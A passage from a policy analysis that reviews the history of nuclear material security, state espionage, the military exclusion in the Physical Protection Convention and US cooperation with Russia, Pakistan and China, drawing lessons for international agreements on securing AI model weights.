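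Article 56 would have given little legal protection here, because it covers nuclear power stations, not enrichment plants, and Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol. The UN Charter's general ban on the use of force still applied, but the governments involved disagreed about whether the strikes were lawful self-defence. Grossi repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, a position the IAEA's member states had endorsed in earlier resolutions, but he could not stop the strikes.

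The attacks also made it harder to know whether the uranium was secure. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's remaining inspectors left in early July 2025. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information. By then the agency had been unable to verify the stock for five months. A thief, Iranian or foreign, would have had a better chance of taking some of the uranium without outsiders noticing.

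Hostile states can agree not to attack each other's nuclear sites. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement in 1988 and have exchanged lists of the sites it covers every January since 1992, including after armed clashes. But an attack is highly visible and either side could answer it in kind, while spying is harder to answer because spies try to leave no visible trace.

### What states took from one another

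The Soviet Union's theft of American bomb secrets is the best-documented case. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon and confessed in 1950. Theodore Hall, another physicist at the laboratory, also passed on information about it. Decrypted Soviet cables and documents from Russian archives support this account, and few historians now doubt the main facts. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

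The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. The historian David Holloway judged that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spying probably saved two or three years at most. Soviet agents did obtain tiny samples of enriched uranium and uranium-233 from Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, but these were useful only for analysis and far too small for a weapon.

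At the end of the war, the Soviet Union also took more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide from Germany, which Soviet scientists credited with saving about a year. American troops removed a larger quantity of uranium ore. Both seizures were of natural uranium, not weapons-usable material.

Khan's theft gave Pakistan the means to make weapons-usable material. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He had access to designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes, and translated some of the German technical documents. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with design information and knowledge of who supplied the parts. Pakistan's early centrifuges were recognisably based on the European designs.

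The evidence for this is strong, although the courts never settled it. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. It is less clear whether he was stealing for a state from the beginning. He seems to have volunteered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974 while already working in the Netherlands, so he may have started as an employee with a grudge or a cause and become a government's agent later.

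Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya also received drawings for a nuclear weapon. The centrifuge technology drew on the designs stolen from the Netherlands. Passing it on took years and a network of workshops, because each buyer needed machines as well as drawings.

The NUMEC case is the most serious one in which a state is suspected of stealing weapons-usable material itself. NUMEC, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation, processed highly enriched uranium at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 American officials found that more than 90 kilograms of it was unaccounted for, enough for at least three bombs at 25 kilograms each. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, had close ties to Israel, and Rafi Eitan, a senior Israeli intelligence officer, visited the plant in 1968.

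Some officials at the Central Intelligence Agency concluded that Israel had obtained the uranium. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later argued publicly for that view. But processing plants of the time lost uranium in pipes, filters, floors and waste, and workers recovered some while dismantling the Apollo site. Shapiro denied any diversion until his death, and prosecutors never charged him. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in 2009 that it had found no specific evidence of a diversion but could not rule one out. The suspicion is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't prove it.

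Even if Israel did take the uranium, its arsenal did not depend on it, because its main weapons material was plutonium from the reactor that France helped it build at Dimona. Israel is also widely believed to have arranged for about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate to disappear from a cargo ship in 1968. Like the uranium from Germany, the concentrate was raw material for a reactor or an enrichment plant.

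The claims about China are harder to assess because the most important evidence is secret. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including the W88, the most modern one carried by submarines. It said the thefts had put Chinese weapons design on a par with American design.

The US intelligence agencies had been more cautious in an assessment a month earlier. They found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably accelerated its work on new warheads. They could not determine whether China had obtained complete designs, and they noted that Chinese scientists had also used public sources and their own research. Several scholars at Stanford University published a critique accusing the Cox report of errors and unsupported conclusions. The case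 against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators had suspected of helping China, collapsed in 2000. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information and was never charged with spying. China probably stole something useful, but the claim that it stole its modern arsenal goes well beyond the public evidence. In any case, China had been making its own weapons-usable material since the 1960s.

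### Why leaving out state thieves cost little

In each of the well-supported cases, the state stole knowledge or took natural uranium, then made its own weapons-usable material. There is no publicly confirmed case of one state stealing enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium from another to build a bomb. The known cases are few and skewed towards failures that became public, since a government that had stolen plutonium would keep quiet about it, and the government that lost it might too. The NUMEC case shows that, in the 1960s at least, even a good investigation might not settle whether a theft had happened.

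There are several plausible reasons for this pattern. A state that wants an arsenal needs a steady supply of material, which one burglary cannot provide. Getting caught with stolen plutonium could start a crisis or a war. Copied drawings are easier to carry, and their theft is easier to deny. States might also have stolen more material if it had been badly guarded. In that case, protection designed to stop terrorists also kept out governments, at least those unwilling to send soldiers.

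States have had an easier way to misuse foreign help, by accepting it for peaceful purposes and then breaking the understanding. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Safeguards, rather than security measures, are meant to detect that kind of diversion.

The pattern is consistent enough to explain why the nuclear agreements could leave out state thieves without much harm. Better locks on plutonium stores would not have stopped Fuchs or Khan, because neither needed to steal plutonium. To protect the kind of secrets Fuchs and Khan took, governments relied on classification, which limits who may see information, and counterintelligence, which looks for spies. Each country ran its own programs, with poor results. Fuchs confessed only after the Soviet test. Dutch officials became suspicious of Khan in 1975, but he was still able to leave,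 and the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest him.

Nuclear security survived these failures because the secrets were not enough to make a bomb. A state that stole them still spent several years building plants, buying parts and making mistakes. Other governments could use that time to detect the programme, block purchases or apply pressure, even if they often failed.

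Model weights are information, and states did steal nuclear information, so the nuclear record gives no reason to expect hostile states to leave weights alone. An agreement on weights that did not cover state thieves would omit the kind of theft at which states have been most successful. Stolen weights are also close to a finished product, so the delay between theft and use, which made the earlier losses tolerable, would be much shorter.

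The design basis threat would also work differently for an AI company. Armies seldom attack nuclear plants, so a regulator can ask the owner to handle the likely attackers and leave the exceptional ones to the government. For AI companies, attempted theft by foreign intelligence services is an ordinary risk. If a regulator required only what a private company could manage by itself, it would leave one of the main threats to the government, which would need a way to defend computers it doesn't own. The American rule is more useful as an example of how a regulator can specify an attacker's skills, tools and patience without specifying who sent him. Governments that would never sign a text accusing one another of theft might accept a standard written in those terms.

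## Why the exclusions made agreement possible, and the case for ending them

Governments that distrust one another still have a reason to cooperate on nuclear security, because terrorists could use plutonium stolen in one country to attack another. But a government that wants evidence that others protect their material well has to ask for information, and details of guards, alarms and transport routes would also help a rival plan an attack or judge the size of an arsenal.

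### The bargain

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce an exclusion. Suppose two rival governments are deciding whether to show each other how they protect their sites. For each type of site they both show, each government gains 3, because terrorists are less likely to get hold of the other's material. Each loses 1 by showing its civilian stores and 5 by showing its warhead sites. An agreement that covered only civilian stores would therefore leave each government 2 better off. If the agreement also covered warhead sites, each would gain another 3 but lose another 5, which would cancel the benefit and leave neither with a reason to sign.

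Some military material is less sensitive than a warhead, though the example treats it all alike. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Building International Confidence in the Security of Military Materials* points out that some forms of the material, and some of the facilities involved, are not inherently sensitive. For uranium in bulk storage, the harm from disclosure may be closer to 1 than to 5. The bargain therefore justifies a narrower exclusion than the one in the Physical Protection Convention.

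The drawback in the example also comes from disclosure rather than protection. A treaty could require governments to guard military material to a certain level without making them reveal how. The convention requires little disclosure even about civilian sites, so secrecy alone doesn't explain why governments refused to accept a written duty.

A ban on theft by states would make each government safer from foreign spies if the others complied, but each would have to give up whatever its own spies might steal. The countries with the best intelligence services would lose the most, and they are often the ones whose participation matters most. None of them could easily check that a rival had stopped. An agreement against terrorists is much easier to sign because it rarely requires a government to stop doing anything it wants to do.

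### What the negotiators argued about

The IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1982) collects the official records of the original negotiations. They begin with a 1977 American draft that already excluded material, facilities and transports "used for military purposes". A note attached to the draft explained what the exclusion did but gave no reason for it.

Delegates discussed the article in Vienna on 1 November 1977. One proposal was to delete the military exception, and another was to make governments promise to protect military material at least as strictly as the convention required for civilian material. One argument for the exception was that civilian shipments were more vulnerable and that the few states moving military material already protected it better. The reply was that nobody should discount the risks to military shipments. Delegates also heard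 that the exception covered all military uses, including submarine fuel.

The rapporteur, the official who summarised each day's meeting, did not list secrecy among the points for that discussion, but it came up over other articles. There was a request for wording that would let states consult one another without disclosing details of their security measures. Some delegations worried that the word "all", in an article on help with criminal proceedings, might oblige them to reveal classified information. Governments that had these worries about a largely civilian agreement would presumably have worried more about warheads.

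In April 1978 a working group failed to agree on whether the convention should cover military material. Forty governments met informally that September and reached a compromise, which many would accept only as a whole. The convention would be limited to civilian material, and its preamble would recognise the importance of protecting military material. The Soviet Union entered a reservation even to the sentence about the preamble. It would probably have rejected an agreement with binding rules for military material, and the United States, which had proposed the exclusion, might have done so too.

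As a compromise, Argentina proposed that the duties to recover stolen material and to prosecute or extradite thieves also apply to military material once it had left military control. The proposal would not have required any government to reveal how it guarded a warhead, yet it was left out of the convention. Secrecy about sites was therefore probably not the only obstacle. Governments may also not have wanted to admit a loss or accept any outside rule about their arsenals.

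Some delegations resisted outside rules on civilian material too. In February 1979 they insisted that physical protection was a matter of national sovereignty and that the convention should not be a first step towards covering domestic facilities. The records fit a general dislike of outside supervision about as well as they fit a bargain over secrets. The rapporteur's summaries are brief and usually don't attribute arguments to particular countries, so we can't determine each government's motives from them.

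There is even less evidence that governments left out hostile states to protect their own spying. The American drafters took their legal articles from treaties against hijacking, aircraft sabotage and attacks on diplomats, and described most of the offences as nuclear variants of ordinary theft, burglary and conspiracy. Those treaties deal with individuals whom governments prosecute or extradite. When a delegation objected that the term "sub-national groups" usually meant ethnic minorities, the meeting changed it to "groups of individuals". The drafters may have left out hostile governments because the treaties they copied did not cover them, and governments that valued their own spying would have had no reason to add them.

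According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, a former member of the IAEA's board said the 2005 amendment's clause on armed forces was meant to protect troops from liability if they damaged a nuclear facility while defending it. That stated purpose did not involve espionage. Critics feared the clause would let armies attack civilian facilities with impunity. The argument contributed to a three-year deadlock, which China helped end in January 2005 by proposing compromise wording.

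In the IAEA's record of the conference that adopted the amendment, Brazil said that the clause created a loophole and that a precise definition of "military forces" would have helped. Another IAEA record from the conference shows that Russia opposed defining "armed forces". Turkey was willing to do without a definition if including one would keep countries from joining. Turkey came closest to openly stating the bargain, which was to accept a weaker text in return for more members.

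### Failures in military custody

Terrorists will go wherever protection is weakest, so the case for ending the military exclusion depends partly on how secure military sites are. Governments with nuclear weapons usually say that their armed forces guard these sites well. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who headed the organisation controlling Pakistan's military nuclear programme, suggested that outsiders should take the country's "solemn word" for this. Fitzpatrick and colleagues collected cases that make such assurances hard to accept.

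In 2007, personnel at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The aircraft stood unguarded overnight and then flew 1,500 miles to a base in Louisiana, where it was unguarded again until a maintenance crew realised what it was carrying. The weapons were unguarded for 36 hours in total.

In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 complex, the main American store of weapons-grade uranium. They cut through four fences, got past faulty cameras, painted slogans and hammered at the concrete. Guards ignored the alarms. The activists spent one and a half to two hours inside the perimeter, depending on the account, but never entered the building that held the uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general later found "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response.

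The following year, as many as 50 British defence ministry police came under investigation for allegedly sleeping on duty and skipping patrols at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and dismantles Britain's warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2015 study group placed the case at Burghfield, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues place it at Aldermaston, the establishment's other main site.

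In 1993, thieves stole two fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of HEU from a Russian naval storage facility near Murmansk. In another case, thieves took fuel containing 4.5 kilograms of HEU from a shipyard, and the navy noticed only because someone had left the back door of the storage area open. Most of the culprits were officers or contractors working with Russia's Northern Fleet. Both thefts involved far less than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its working figure for a bomb, and the uranium was well below weapons grade.

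The Russian thefts are the strongest evidence, because uranium left military custody. In the American and British cases nobody stole anything, and the study group said that nuclear material was not in danger of theft at Y-12 or Burghfield. Together the cases show that military ownership doesn't guarantee good security, but not that military sites are worse than civilian ones, which have also had serious failures. Four armed men broke into South Africa's civilian nuclear research centre at Pelindaba in November 2007, disabled alarms and shot someone, though they did not reach the area where the HEU was stored. Secrecy also skews the comparison, since the public hears far more about failures in Britain and the United States than in other nuclear-armed countries.

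Also, an international standard probably wouldn't have prevented the failure at Y-12. The complex had fences, cameras, alarms and armed guards, but some of the equipment was broken and the guards didn't respond properly. Extending the IAEA's recommendations to such a site would change little unless outsiders also tested whether staff followed them.

### Proposals from 2015 and 2016

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's study group, chaired by the former British defence secretary Des Browne and the former US senators Richard Lugar and Sam Nunn, recommended that countries secure military material at least as well as comparable civilian material. Each country would have a design basis threat or something similar, realistic exercises against mock intruders, and an overseer independent of whoever held the material, though the overseer could belong to the armed forces.

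The group also suggested ways of reassuring other countries. Governments could publish their total stocks, the titles of their security regulations and the harmless parts of investigations into failures, as the US Energy Department had done after the Y-12 break-in. They could describe their protection of military material in the reports they already send to the UN committee on Resolution 1540. Experts from one country could review another's security under "managed access", in which the two sides agree on how visitors can do their work without seeing secrets. If even that was too sensitive, a "trusted agent", a respected security expert from the host country or a close ally, could vouch for the site.

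In a 2016 report that Switzerland commissioned from three research institutes, Fitzpatrick and colleagues made similar recommendations and looked for existing bodies that could carry them out. They said reviewers could discuss how a country screens its staff without visiting any secret site. They also found a precedent in nuclear safety. In 1986 governments agreed to notify one another of civilian nuclear accidents, and the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states said they would voluntarily report accidents outside the civilian sector too. Countries could do something similar under the Physical Protection Convention, which already requires parties to inform one another of the laws that put it into effect. Fitzpatrick and colleagues considered a formal amendment to cover military material "highly unrealistic".

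Most of these proposals try to make disclosure less harmful. In the earlier example, if managed access reduced the harm of showing a warhead site from 5 to 2, cooperation would be worth 1 to each government. But hiding more from the visitors would probably also reduce the benefit, because they would learn less about whether the protection worked. Trusted agents have the same weakness, since an American expert who vouched for a British site might convince France but probably not Russia.

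Reducing the amount of material avoids this problem because the eliminated material no longer needs guarding. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggested running naval reactors on low-enriched uranium. This could allow the US to dilute 140 tonnes of HEU that was set aside at the time for its ships and submarines. The US naval reactors office had said in 2014 that it might be possible to develop low-enriched fuel for this purpose over 20 to 25 years.

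### The governments' objections

Fitzpatrick and colleagues interviewed officials from most of the nuclear-armed states. One objection from some states was that classification rules would make it difficult to let IAEA review teams into military sites, and some were reluctant to admit them even to civilian ones. Secrecy is a good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from deployed warheads, but a weaker reason for refusing to publish the titles of regulations or to promise in public to follow the IAEA's recommendations. Britain reported to the UN in 2013 that security at its non-civil sites was in line with those recommendations, and the United States said in 2016 that its own standards met or exceeded them.

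Some officials also insisted that the IAEA was a technical body with a mandate for civilian material only. Under its statute, the agency must not "further any military purpose". Fitzpatrick and colleagues answered that protecting material against theft does not further a military purpose, so the statute should not prevent the IAEA from helping. The agency had also dealt with military material before. It had helped verify the end of Iraq's weapons programme, accounted for material from South Africa's, and worked with Russia and the United States on ways to check material from weapons without revealing secrets.

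The legal answer is convincing, but the precedents are less so. In Iraq and South Africa, the IAEA dealt with weapons programmes that had ended, and its work with Russia and the United States concerned material they no longer needed for defence. None of this work required a government to show outsiders how it guarded an arsenal it intended to keep.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues thought politics was the greatest obstacle. Governments feared that a debate about guarding military material would turn into a debate about giving it up. In 2015 Switzerland persuaded the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, to include a paragraph on nuclear disarmament in its resolution on nuclear security. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states considered it inappropriate to mix the two subjects. The 2016 report probably did little to reassure them, since Switzerland had commissioned it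 and it included an addendum on how better security could help disarmament.

### What changed after 2016

The study group had proposed that countries with military material make a joint commitment at the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, including a promise to match or exceed the IAEA's recommendations. The United States tried and failed to build support for a joint statement on military material. The 2016 summit was the last, so supporters also lost the only regular meeting where national leaders dealt with nuclear security. Britain and the United States each published some information about their arrangements, and their officials met in August 2016 to discuss the physical security of nuclear weapons. They were already close allies, so this was the easiest kind of cooperation to arrange.

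The parties to the amended Physical Protection Convention met in Vienna in 2022 to review it, judged it adequate and left the text unchanged. Earlier IAEA resolutions had achieved little with general language, since even those that mentioned all nuclear material gave the agency a role only for civilian material. No international standard for military material appears to have followed.

Other signs suggest that governments became less open in these years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* (2023) reports that the median score for countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points on its nuclear security index, the first decline since the index began. Eleven of these 22 countries scored lower than in 2020 for the assurances they gave others. Only Belarus and the United Kingdom improved on that measure, by hosting peer reviews. These scores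 do not directly measure security at military sites, but governments that were offering less reassurance in general were unlikely to start offering it about their most sensitive material.

In *Cooperative Risk Management and Reduction*, Holgate also described a loss of momentum after the summits and noted that American nuclear security cooperation with Russia had stopped, partly because relations between the two countries had worsened. She proposed that countries work together as equals to manage nuclear risks over the long term, in a framework that could include military material. The framework would be a guiding philosophy that imposed no new duties, so it would still depend on governments' willingness to take part.

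The original convention's 1980 preamble, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, mentions the importance of protecting both domestic and military material. In 2005 governments extended the binding rules on protection to domestic civilian material, but not to military material. Membership also grew, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)* listed 163 ratifications by April 2026.

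The nuclear record gives little reason to expect that a narrow agreement will eventually cover what it first left out. Even the extension to civilian sites took 25 years to agree and another 11 to enter into force. Governments negotiating over model weights could still decide that a limited agreement was worth having, as the Physical Protection Convention has been. But they should judge it by what it would protect when they signed it, not by the hope that rivals would later add the most sensitive systems.

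## When rival states helped secure one another's weapons and military material

The treaties do not cover military material, but governments have sometimes helped one another protect it through separate arrangements between two or three countries. The United States took part in all the well-documented cases, usually because it feared that another country's warheads might be detonated without authorization or that terrorists might get hold of that country's plutonium. These cases are the best evidence of how much help a government will offer a rival in securing its nuclear weapons and material, and how much the rival will accept.

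### Telling the Soviet Union about locks

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an allied pilot from taking off with one. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, became an early advocate of PALs. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in NATO's forces.

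Kennedy's officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would have been as deadly to Americans as one ordered by Moscow. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan, expecting Soviet officials to take note. He explained the general idea but not the circuits or the codes. The disclosure took almost no effort, and it was safe because knowing that a weapon has a combination lock doesn't help anyone open it. It also required no continuing programme that either government could later break off.

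It is hard to tell how much the disclosure helped. The Soviet Union developed its own code systems, but its leaders cared a great deal about central control and might have wanted locks without American advice. They also kept many warheads apart from the troops who would fire them.

Later PALs were harder to share. Designers placed them deeper inside the weapon, so that a thief with time and tools could not simply wire around them, and made some disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining how to build such a lock requires discussing the warhead around it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats PALs as a precedent for AI but warns that technical help on safety could also advance a rival's capabilities.

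### American money at Russian bases

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia inherited most of its huge arsenal and could barely pay the people guarding it. Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar programmes, named after two of the senators who later chaired the study group on military material. The Americans started with transport, supplying equipment to make railway wagons safer and armoured blankets to shield warheads from gunfire. Work on the sites grew through the 1990s.

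By 2007, the US Energy and Defense Departments reported that they had improved security at 62 Russian warhead sites, and they planned to help with 35 more by the end of 2008. These figures come from *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The work included 25 sites belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based long-range missiles. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had agreed on the upgrades at those 25 sites in 2005. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the American warhead complex, announced their completion in *Security Upgrades Completed at 25 Russian Nuclear Warhead Sites* (2007). The trade publication Defense Daily put the cost at about $150 million since 2003, or $6 million a site.

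The Russian navy was an especially willing partner. After the fuel thefts from its Northern Fleet, it accepted American help securing its stores of fresh reactor fuel, and later let the Americans work on warhead sites. DefenceTalk's *US Helps Russia Secure Nuclear Sites Against Theft, Attack* reported that the upgrades eventually reached 50 naval nuclear sites. Maerli (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Naval Security Upgrades*, called the naval work highly successful and attributed much of that success to its flexible, step-by-step approach and the trust the two sides developed.

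Both countries had secrets to protect at these sites. According to NNSA's *Security Upgrades Completed in Russian Northern Fleet* (2003), the American team worked with the Russian navy and the Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow research centre. The institute had worked on naval reactors for decades, so Russian officers could deal with people they already knew. Russian contractors did much of the construction. Where Russia would not admit American staff, the Americans sometimes accepted photographs or videos as proof that the work was finished. The Defense Department also shipped fencing and sensors for Russian troops to install, because Russia at first kept Americans out of many warhead stores.

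This was a compromise. The Russians revealed where some of their weak points were, and the Americans spent money on sites they could not always inspect, with less assurance that anyone would maintain the equipment. Even at the height of the cooperation, when Russia needed the money and the two presidents were on good terms, Russia refused all access to two of its most important sites. Both held vast amounts of nuclear material, and specialists understood them to be Russia's plants for assembling and dismantling warheads.

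GAO pointed out that the Energy Department counted a building holding nuclear material as "secured" once it had received limited upgrades, even if more comprehensive ones were still to come. The official count of secured buildings therefore overstated how much of the work was complete.

The two governments worked on the weapons themselves under a separate 1994 agreement. Their warhead scientists used it to exchange unclassified information about safety and security. This work was technically harder than putting up fences, and it depended on scientists who had started visiting one another's laboratories in 1992.

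Cooperation broke down in stages. In 2012 Russia said that it would not renew the main Nunn-Lugar agreement on its existing terms, partly because it no longer wanted to be treated as a recipient of aid. The agreement lapsed in June 2013, and a narrower one replaced it, without the Russian defence ministry. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and that December it told American officials that it would refuse most further joint work on its territory. In a 2020 report, GAO found that American involvement had improved the security of Russian nuclear material, but that some planned upgrades were unfinished when cooperation ended and little was known about current conditions. Fences and cameras can outlast cooperation, but they wear out, and the Americans could no longer see whether anyone was replacing them.

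### Checking a warhead part without seeing it

The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. The two governments wanted a way to show that plutonium from dismantled weapons would never go back into warheads. Much of it was still in weapon components whose shape, weight and composition were secret. An IAEA inspector who measured a component with ordinary instruments would learn details of bomb design that neither government wanted to reveal and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them good reason to withhold.

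Their answer was an instrument with an information barrier. Detectors measured the gamma rays and neutrons from the component while it stayed inside a closed container. A computer, shielded so that no signal could leak out, checked the results against agreed thresholds. The tests could include whether plutonium was present, whether the mass was above a minimum, and whether the isotopes were in proportions typical of weapons. The inspector saw only a green or red light for each test. In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated the method to Russian visitors at Los Alamos using a real weapon component.

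A box that reveals so little is also hard to trust. The owner must be sure that it doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector must be sure that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green for something else. Whichever side builds the instrument, the other will have doubts. The engineers proposed ways to reduce this problem, such as testing the instrument on unclassified samples and letting inspectors choose at random between identical copies, one of which they could take apart. They never had to make these methods work for years in a real store.

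By September 2002 the partners had drafted a model legal agreement and done much of the technical groundwork, and they declared the task complete. But they had not settled how much material to include or who would pay for the inspections, and the Bush and Putin governments had little interest in taking it further. The IAEA never verified any components under the arrangement. Even if it had, the checks would have been closer to safeguards than to security, and would not have prevented theft.

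American, British and Russian specialists dealt with security more directly in a series of exchanges between 2008 and 2013, comparing how they protected military sites and visiting places such as Y-12. Fitzpatrick and colleagues wanted governments to build on such exchanges. The exchanges differed from Nunn-Lugar in that no government received aid and each could learn from the other two. Little is publicly known about what changed as a result. The break-in at Y-12 happened while the exchanges were still under way, so showing a site to foreign experts evidently did not guarantee that it was well run. The exchanges did not continue once relations with Russia worsened.

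### Equipment for Pakistan

Pakistan has been more of a wary partner than a rival to the United States, but neither trusted the other with its nuclear secrets. After September 2001, American officials were alarmed to learn that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had since secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan protect its arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment, training in the United States for Pakistani staff, and a training centre in Pakistan that was still unfinished in 2007.

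Pakistan protected its secrets by keeping the Americans away from its weapons. It would not show them the sites or tell them exactly how it used all the equipment, so American officials could not judge the quality of the protection they were paying for. A. Q. Khan's sales had already shown how little they knew about the country's nuclear programme.

American officials considered offering Pakistan permissive action links (PALs) but decided against it, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping any other country acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable its warheads. It accepted equipment it could use without supervision but was suspicious of anything that would go inside a weapon. Neither government has published a full account of the programme, so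 it isn't clear how long the help lasted.

### The Chinese and American laboratories

Cooperation with China went furthest among scientists and achieved the least at military sites. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is the fullest account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and was one of the main advocates of working with China, so he is hardly neutral about its benefits, but he includes a good deal that is awkward for the American side.

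In 1982 Agnew, by then retired from Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for American help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. The Energy Department refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. The argument was weaker for China than for Pakistan, because China had tested a bomb before 1967, which made it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, although it had not yet joined. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

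China needed the help. When Hecker first toured the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre in Beijing, in March 1994, he found nuclear safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded from their conversations that China had built its warheads mainly for reliability. The designs apparently did not rule out a nuclear explosion if a warhead's conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a crash, so China relied on careful handling.

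Hecker proposed starting with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, and moving on to warhead safety and security later. In July 1994 the State Department approved a programme between the two countries' laboratories but at first limited it to non-proliferation and safeguards. Officials from six American departments and agencies supervised the contacts because many in Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's links with the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. According to Hecker, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons scientists because of this supervision.

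Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the institute Hecker had toured in 1994. The laboratories showed Chinese officials how locks, sensors and accounting systems could work together to protect nuclear material. China's weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, was involved, but the model system was in a civilian building, so in practice the programme barely extended to military material.

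The Cox committee's report on Chinese espionage ended the programme in 1999. According to Brandt and Hecker (2023) in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, the committee alleged that China was using the exchanges to gather intelligence, and China's defence nuclear community then suspended direct contact with the American laboratories. Contact was also politically damaging in Washington. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the US intelligence agencies, had urged the government to weigh the possible value of scientific contacts for safety and non-proliferation, but few in Congress paid attention to this advice.

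An attempt to resume the work failed over how to describe the earlier cooperation. In 2004 the head of China's weapons programme, General Qian Shaojun, asked the Energy Department to state in writing that the cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who led the NNSA, told Hecker that he could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Chinese scientists wanted the statement to restore their reputations, because the Cox report had led many Chinese to believe that their most honoured bomb scientists had merely copied American designs.

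Civilian cooperation recovered, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics the two countries improved protection at 11 Chinese facilities with large radioactive sources. In January 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. According to Thorpe (2026), of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the centre trains staff from across the Asia-Pacific to detect intruders, respond to armed attacks and stop smugglers.

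Some of this probably reached China's military sites. Hecker believes that the weapons laboratory learned from the civilian institute and that security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites as a result. But he acknowledges that the Americans are not sure how much the military side adopted, because they lost direct contact with it. The improvement at civilian sites, which he saw over about 40 visits, is much better supported.

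Official talks on nuclear security have since stopped again. NTI (2026) blames strategic competition between the two countries. Non-governmental experts still meet, most recently in July 2026 at the Beijing centre. In their earlier work with Chinese colleagues, Brandt and Hecker avoided the risk of giving away technology by focusing on what terrorists might do and what a security system must achieve. They reasoned that China could already build whatever hardware it wanted.

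### Ding's explanation

The United States told the Soviet Union about PALs at the height of the Cold War but refused to help China with them 20 years later, when the two countries were on better terms. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) tries to explain such inconsistencies. Other scholars had pointed out that a country giving help might seem to approve of the other's arsenal, encourage the other to take more risks with its weapons, or face a political backlash at home. Ding argues that the technology itself also matters.

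Another country can copy a simple device once it knows the basic idea, as happened with the first PALs. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people pick up by working together and cannot easily write down. Scientists can pass this on only through long conversations, in which a careless answer could reveal a secret, so they need to know and trust their counterparts well enough to judge what they can safely say. Helping another country with complex technologies therefore requires an established working relationship between the two countries' experts, as well as a government that wants to help.

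Ding tests this on four cases.

| Case | Technology | Working relationship between experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Weak | United States shared it |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | United States shared it |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Limited | United States withheld it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | United States withheld it |

The Soviet case fits Ding's mechanism well, and so does the Russian one, where laboratory visits came before the agreement on warhead safety. Hecker's plan for China also supports it. He wanted to start with uncontroversial science because he thought scientists would have to trust one another before they could discuss warheads.

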